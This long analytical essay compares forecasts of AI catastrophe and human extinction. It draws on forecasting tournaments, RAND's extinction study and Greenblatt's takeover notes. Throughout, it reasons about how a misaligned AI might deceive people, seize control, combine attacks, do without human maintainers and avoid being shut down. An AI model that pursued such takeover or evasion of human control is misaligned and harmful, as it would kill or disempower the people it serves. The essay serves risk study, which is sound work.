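After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. In a separate question, it asked them to assume that the world economy had grown by more than 15 percent in a single year by then. The table shows the median extinction forecasts from Hadshar's post. The first row covers only the participants who also answered the later survey.

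| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| General AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| General AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

When told to assume general AI, superforecasters gave a chance of extinction by 2100 more than four times as high as their original forecast for extinction caused by AI. The rise could be partly or even wholly a result of the wording, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the chance of human extinction and did not mention a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1 percent and the experts' was 6 percent, exactly the figures they gave when told to assume general AI. Still, many respondents may have read the later question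 as being about AI, given the topic.

The institute didn't ask about catastrophe under the same assumption, so there is no published ratio for a world with general AI, but the mixture model can give a rough one. Suppose that misuse and war have a 1.4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity whether or not general AI arrives, and that a rogue catastrophe can happen only if it does. If half of rogue catastrophes ended in extinction, rogue AI would need to add about 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe for the chance of extinction to reach 1 percent. The ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk would then be about 3 in a world with general AI and 67 in a world without it. The published ratio of 5.6 would be an average over these two cases and wouldn't describe either of them well.

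This would also make the ratio depend heavily on when people expect general AI. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' answers imply that they gave it at most a 22 percent chance of arriving by 2070. They put the risk of extinction at 1 percent if it does arrive by then, so a higher chance would push their overall figure above 0.225 percent. Anyone who thinks general AI is much more likely than that should probably expect a smaller gap than the superforecasters did.

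### Forecasters who predicted other people well

Other results from the tournament suggest a larger gap. Hadshar separates out the 16 superforecasters and five AI experts who were in the top fifth of their group at reciprocal scoring, or predicting other people's forecasts.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
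| Top superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% | 21 |
| All AI experts (30) | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Top AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% | 12.5 |

The top superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe almost as likely as their colleagues did, but thought extinction less than a quarter as likely. If half of all rogue AI catastrophes end in extinction, the top superforecasters' ratio of catastrophe to extinction, 21, implies that rogue systems cause about 7 percent of AI catastrophes. The top experts' ratio implies 13 percent.

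Some evidence suggests that people who predict others' views well also make better short-range forecasts, which is a reason to give the top scorers more weight. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts at predicting others' views only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge of that community. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks, so better short-range forecasts would give little reason to trust the top scorers' figures for extinction.

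The ratios also vary widely by date. The top superforecasters' ratio is 10 for 2030, 230 for 2050 and 21 for 2100, while the top experts' ratio is 100, about 6 and 12.5 for the same years. There are only five top experts, so each of their medians is one person's answer. Hadshar's post gives the top scorers' forecasts only for AI, so the comparison with nuclear war is incomplete. People who gave very low figures for extinction from AI may well have given very low ones for nuclear weapons too, in which case AI would still have the smaller gap.

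### Skeptics and worried experts in 2023

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

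Over the project, the skeptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord did, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for a million years. A regime that permanently subjugated billions of people would not have counted if the economy stayed large.

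The institute also asked for the probabilities of several more specific outcomes by 2100, at one participant's suggestion. These probabilities are the study's closest equivalent to a pair of forecasts for catastrophe and extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
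| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half without extinction | 1% | 5% |

The skeptics put the three kinds of extinction at about 0.06 percent in total, and losing half the population and surviving at 1 percent. Their forecasts imply that about one in twenty of these disasters would end in extinction, compared with about three in four for the concerned group. The tournament defined a catastrophe as losing a tenth of humanity, a much smaller disaster than losing half, so both groups would presumably see a bigger gap if they used that definition.

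The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe was, but the 2023 groups disagreed even more about how often one would end in extinction. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 5 for a halved population and by a factor of several hundred for intentional extinction by AI. The institute chose participants because they disagreed about existential catastrophe, so the study was bound to exaggerate the split. The groups are also small, and adding up medians gives only a rough estimate. Still, the skeptics' ratio is far closer to the ratios for nuclear war and pathogens than one would expect from the tournament's 5.6, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters.

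The table also shows a weakness in the mixture model. The model fits the concerned group well, since they attribute about 97 percent of their extinction risk to AI acting by itself, on purpose or by accident. But the skeptics attribute about half of theirs to people misusing AI. If many superforecasters in the tournament thought like the skeptics, the model overstates the share of rogue AI in their forecasts.

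### What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

The skeptics' written comments help explain why they expected so many survivors. One participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, put a 1.5 percent chance on AI killing at least 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but had initially put only 0.2 percent on existential catastrophe. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by then that almost any disaster on this scale, other than an asteroid strike, would involve it. A nuclear war caused by an AI-driven shift in the balance of power would probably count as an AI catastrophe.

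A wider definition of AI risk includes more disasters with survivors. If half of the superforecasters' nuclear risk were counted as AI risk, their AI ratio would rise from 5.6 to about 10, even though their views about nuclear weapons and rogue systems had not changed. For the same reason, the ratio could rise over time as armies and laboratories use more AI.

Some worried participants also see a gap, but theirs is between losing control and extinction. One lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65 to 55 percent after thinking more about futures where an AI takes over and people survive, at least for a while. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project gave extremely bad outcomes from AI about the same probability as the concerned group did, but thought extinction might be five times less likely than those outcomes. This factor of 5 isn't comparable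 to the superforecasters' 5.6, because a takeover that killed fewer than a tenth of humanity could be an extremely bad outcome without being a catastrophe in the tournament's sense.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in the median country's average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40 percent chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the skeptics' was 30 percent.

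| Period in which the bad outcome occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is true if "catastrophe" includes widespread misery. The skeptics gave a 7.6 percent chance of catastrophe before 2100. Most of that comes from low life satisfaction, to which they gave 6.5 percent in total, and only about 1 percent comes from mass death. The agreement over 1,000 years is therefore weak evidence of how many AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

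The skeptics seem to have given low figures for extinction partly because they expected AI's effects to come later. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics thought that robots would lag behind, that society would be slow to adopt new systems, and that some important tasks would still need people. One said that building a superintelligent system, having it become misaligned and then having it kill everyone would each take a long time, and that the risk in later centuries was a different matter.

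The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. This is a fair reply to the team that wrote about raccoons, because few of the extinct species were enough of a threat for people to hunt down every last one. However, some species, including raccoons, did survive alongside people.

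The project also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' minds. One of the most useful for the skeptics was whether top superforecasters would by then see at least a 90 percent chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. Many skeptics had argued that extinction was unlikely because killing everyone in a short time is hard, so a yes would remove one of their main reasons. The answer would make no difference to the median concerned participant. That result may not be reliable, because the question looked about as informative as many others when the institute resampled the 11 answers. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers would find a way to make AI systems share human goals. They seem to have assumed that an AI with the goal of killing everyone would find a way.

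## Whether an AI that sought to leave no survivors would remove the limits

There is an argument behind the concerned group's assumption. A nuclear war stops when governments run out of warheads or stop firing them, and an epidemic stops when it runs out of people to infect. Neither goes back for the people it missed. An AI that was trying to leave no survivors might do so, and the superforecasters' ratios of 54 for nuclear weapons and 80 for engineered pathogens would then be a poor guide to it. The argument makes five claims:

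1. An AI could notice that people had survived, and act again.
2. It could combine several means, so that a place safe from one would be exposed to another.
3. It would have plenty of time.
4. It could keep working after most people, and the industries they run, were gone.
5. It would have a reason to kill the last survivors.

The argument doesn't need an AI that hates people, because a system can cause great harm without being conscious or hostile, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They also think that an argument for extinction has to explain how a disaster would start and also why people would fail to stop it, to adapt to it and to survive it. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't support the others.

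*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts extinction risks by how they start, how they reach a global scale and how they reach everyone, with a layer of defence at each stage. The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio mostly measures the strength of the last layer. A virus that has got past the first two layers must spread well, but that is weak evidence about whether it can reach an island that has closed its ports. An AI that had killed 800 million people while governments fought back would have to be good at planning, deceiving people and acting in the physical world, and those abilities would also help it reach the people on the island.

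### The same disaster with and without an adversary

The invented disease from earlier killed 98 percent of people and left about 160 million alive. If nobody is behind it, the worst is probably over. If the population then grew 2 percent a year, it would reach 8 billion again in about 200 years.

Now suppose that an AI released the disease and is still running. The world looks the same just after the epidemic, but the survivors' prospects are much worse. To get from 160 million people to fewer than 5,000, the AI would need three more attacks as deadly as the first, or fifteen that each kill half of the people left. The strongest part of the argument is that none of these attacks has to be nearly perfect, because much of the case for survival after a pandemic is that a single disease would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive.

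But the AI has to be able to strike every time. If it has a 90 percent chance of still being able to strike before each attack, its chance of carrying out all fifteen is about 21 percent. At 80 percent, it is 3.5 percent. Later attacks would also be harder, since the people still alive would be those the earlier attacks failed to reach.

Time also helps the survivors. If 25 years pass between blows and the population grows by 2 percent a year, or 64 percent per interval, a blow that kills half of the people leaves the population only 18 percent smaller than it was after the previous one. Extinction would then take more than 50 blows and about 1,300 years. A patient AI would have to stop the survivors from recovering, and an AI that could do that would in effect already rule them.

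A slow campaign would also raise the ratio for 2100, as a war late in the century does, because the last survivors might die decades after the first attack. The AI ratio of 5.6 could therefore make survivors' long-run chances look better than they are.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, examined some of these claims in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then tried to disprove this by looking for such scenarios. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count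 the collapse of society as extinction.

The RAND team looked at three means of extinction, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion on each.

| Means | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction | Too few warheads for so many scattered people |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction can't be ruled out | Communities that isolate themselves |
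| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but the role of AI is unclear | Secret chemical production on an industrial scale |

Vermeer's view of nuclear weapons is close to Rodriguez's. He thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. On disease, he notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. The team thought deadlier attacks were probably possible, but an AI would still need another way to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

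The third means came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. Anyone making enough of these gases to do this would have to hide a very large industry from international monitors. This threat would exist without AI, and the team couldn't say what an AI would add to it.

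Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to succeed, and that without any one of them the attempt would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

He adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

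An AI that had deliberately killed a tenth of humanity would probably already control some physical systems and be good at deceiving people. Extinction would then depend mostly on whether it wanted everyone dead and whether it could do without human maintainers. In the mixture model, half of rogue AI catastrophes end in extinction. If the two conditions were independent, each would need to hold about 70 percent of the time to produce that figure.

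RAND gives no probabilities. Its hypothesis is also hard to disprove, because that would take a scenario in which the threat is conclusive. The team could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, so pathogens did not disprove the hypothesis, but that does not mean the risk is small. The study is better evidence about what makes extinction difficult than about how often an AI would overcome those difficulties.

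The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three means, and that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. A commenter answered that even a very capable AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should have named one that RAND missed. That is a reasonable demand, because the claim that an AI would think of something can't be tested. One published candidate is an AI's own industry, which could make the Earth unlivable.

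RAND's report also acknowledges that a capable adversary might use several means together, and that the survivors of one disaster would be much more vulnerable to the next. This supports part of the case against treating each means separately, but the report's three scenarios do not show how much easier a combination would make extinction.

### Would it want everyone dead?

An AI that wanted to stop people from interfering with it could do so by killing far fewer people than everyone. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, where the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people and a country of 9 million surrendered. It argues that an AI could take control with few deaths and then kill everyone later, by any means and over any period. When a commenter doubted that losing control would make extinction easier, the reply was that a ruler can order one part of a population to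 kill another.

The example is a good reply to RAND's focus on killing everyone directly. It also weakens the claim that an AI would have a reason to kill the remaining people, because those who have surrendered and can't rebel pose little threat. Someone in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might want people dead so that they can't create other AIs. That is a reason to destroy chip factories and perhaps kill engineers, but a weak reason to hunt down a few thousand people living by fishing on a remote coast.

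Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would still destroy them, because they and the living things around them contain matter and energy it could use. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review describes a similar danger, in which an AI changes the Earth's environment on a large scale without caring whether people survive. On this view, the last villagers would die without anyone looking for them, so RAND's claim that extinction requires intent would hold only for the three means it studied. According to Hadshar's summary, one answer from the tournament's teams was that an AI might look for resources in space instead.

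In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning ones that go badly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of everyone dying within 300 years would be about 25 percent. He attributes the extinction risk to three sources.

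| Source | Approximate chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| AIs expand their industry and make the Earth unlivable | 15% |
| AIs kill people to win power or keep it | 5% |
| AIs want to kill people for its own sake | 4% |

The third row comes closest to an AI that sets out to leave no survivors, and it accounts for only about a sixth of his total. Most of the extinction risk comes from an AI that has other aims and doesn't spare people.

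Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough for an AI to spare people. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have such a preference, but in 20 percent of those cases he expects that it would not save people, for instance because rival AIs are racing each other.

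One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might still be an entire galaxy. An AI that slightly liked having humans around, but liked using galaxies much more, would not give one up to keep them. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up that much, and that people show this willingness all the time when they decline to kill others for a small gain. A reader of Redwood Research's version shared much of his reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would mean that most takeovers end in extinction.

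Nobody has evidence that could settle whether 85 or 15 percent is closer, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. On his figures, a quarter of takeovers leave nobody alive and the rest kill 35 percent of people on average, so at least 46 percent of all takeovers must kill more than a tenth of humanity. Between 25 and 55 percent of these catastrophes would then end in extinction, which makes catastrophe about 2 to 4 times as likely as extinction. The AI experts' forecasts have similarly small ratios, although the deaths in Greenblatt's estimates could be spread over much longer than five years.

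### Could it do without people?

AI systems run on chips, electricity and buildings that people make and repair. In RAND's pandemic scenario, almost everyone dies, including these workers, and the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that started such a pandemic while it still needed human maintenance would destroy itself before it could find the isolated survivors.

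The Observatory replies that an AI could hire people or persuade them to do its work. This seems right for the initial attack, but any workers the AI still needed while killing the last people would count as survivors. Chips, power stations and spare parts come from very long supply chains, and an AI that kept 10,000 technicians to run a small part of them would leave twice as many survivors as the tournament's threshold for extinction allows.

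An AI that sought to leave no survivors would need general-purpose robots that could also build and repair other robots. RAND thought that these were some way off, and the Observatory thinks they might not be. Until they exist, a sensible AI has a strong reason to keep a large part of humanity working. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a simple model of a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than humans and must choose between trading with them and stealing from them. Catastrophe isn't inevitable in the model, and in one version a patient AI pays people in advance for goods it would otherwise have stolen. Patience makes the AI behave better in that version, though it is usually given as a reason to think a hostile AI is dangerous.

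Trade like this only protects people who make something that the AI can't make more cheaply itself, so the protection ends once robots can do everything. By then, however, an AI with its own factories and weapons would have little to fear from people. An AI would therefore have the most reason to kill people when it most needed them. The danger may be greatest between these two stages, when the AI can just manage alone but people could still stop it. After that, the danger comes mainly from AIs that want the land, the energy or the atmosphere for something else.

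### Refuges, and the people in them

The research on refuges is less reassuring if an adversary is behind the disaster. Jehn and colleagues found no place on Earth that would be resilient against every kind of global catastrophe. Isolation, home-grown food, good government and decentralised systems help against many of them, but some of these strengths conflict. An isolated island may keep out a disease and then run short of imported parts. An adversary could choose a second disaster to exploit each refuge's weakness, which natural disasters are unlikely to do.

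An adversary also undermines the calculation that made extinction look so unlikely after a nuclear war. That calculation assumed that groups of survivors would die out independently, and it was most sensitive to the probability *c* that something would wipe them all out together. After a war, *c* is the chance of some unlucky common cause, but with a hostile AI it is the chance that the AI can find and reach every group. That chance could be large if the AI has satellites and many robots, and close to zero if it has just lost its power supply.

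People would also respond. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that for humans to go extinct, their ability to learn about the threat and react to it would have to fail as well. An AI might hide its plans before it attacked, but afterwards the survivors would presumably know that they had an enemy, and could cut networks, attack data centres, scatter and hide. An AI that acted fast would give them little time to do this but would have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. If it acted slowly, both it and its opponents could learn from each attempt.

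Some of the tournament's forecasters argued that an AI might only need to succeed once. This is only true if failure costs it nothing. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *s* of killing everyone, and that after each failure there is a probability *d* that people shut the AI down for good. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

*s* / (*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 5 percent and people never shut the AI down, it is certain to succeed eventually. If *d* is also 5 percent, it succeeds about half the time, and if *d* is 50 percent, it succeeds less than 10 percent of the time. The argument for extinction therefore requires an AI that people can't stop even after it has attacked them. Anyone who believes that will find the rest of the argument easy to accept, and most of the disagreement is probably about this point.

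The argument applies less well to an AI that only helps human attackers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two worries, that people will use extremely powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. In the first case, AI could help attackers create biological, chemical or other weapons. That raises the chance of a catastrophe, but there is no reason to expect it to raise the chance of extinction by a larger factor unless some attackers want everyone dead. An AI that could give such help might also be unable to run its own power stations.

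### Losing control with few deaths

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from two other permanent disasters. One is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any real influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, though people might survive and even prosper. Both would be existential catastrophes in Ord's sense. A takeover like Rotterdam's, with one death for every 7,800 people, would kill about a million people worldwide, far fewer than the 800 million deaths that count as a catastrophe.

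The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio excludes outcomes in which an AI takes permanent control but kills fewer than a tenth of humanity. If the superforecasters had also expected a 2 percent chance of such an outcome by 2100, their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction would still be 2.13 and 0.38 percent, and the ratio would still be 5.6.

The ratio can rise even if humanity is just as likely to lose control. If AIs turned out to be twice as likely to spare some people after a deadly takeover, the extinction forecast might fall to 0.19 percent and the ratio would rise to about 11. Greenblatt guesses that 75 of every 100 takeovers would leave people alive, and he says those people would be disempowered in every case.

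A large ratio of catastrophe to extinction forecasts means different things for different causes. The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would face terrible conditions, but nothing would prevent their descendants from rebuilding. The survivors of an AI takeover might live much better but never again be allowed to decide anything important. The existence of survivors is equally reassuring in both cases to someone who cares only about how many people die, but not to someone who cares about humanity's long-term future, which is the usual reason for treating extinction as much worse than catastrophe.

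Surveys of AI researchers often combine extinction and disempowerment. In a survey of 2,778 researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Some may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, so their answers can't be combined with a forecast of mass death to calculate a ratio. Comparing them directly with the tournament's extinction forecasts also exaggerates how much the two groups disagree about whether people would survive.

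People could also lose control without a takeover. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the researchers behind the idea of "gradual disempowerment" writes that humanity could lose its power and go extinct either quickly, through a rogue AI, or more slowly. In the slow version, governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI because it makes them better or more cheaply, until people no longer have the skills, institutions or bargaining power to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that handing over decisions doesn't amount to disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems and change the rules.

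This process need not kill anyone at any step or look like a disaster in any single year. If it ended in extinction, that would probably happen well after 2100, through falling births or a loss of resources people need. A forecaster who was certain that the process would occur, and saw no other danger from AI, could correctly answer zero to both of the tournament's AI questions.
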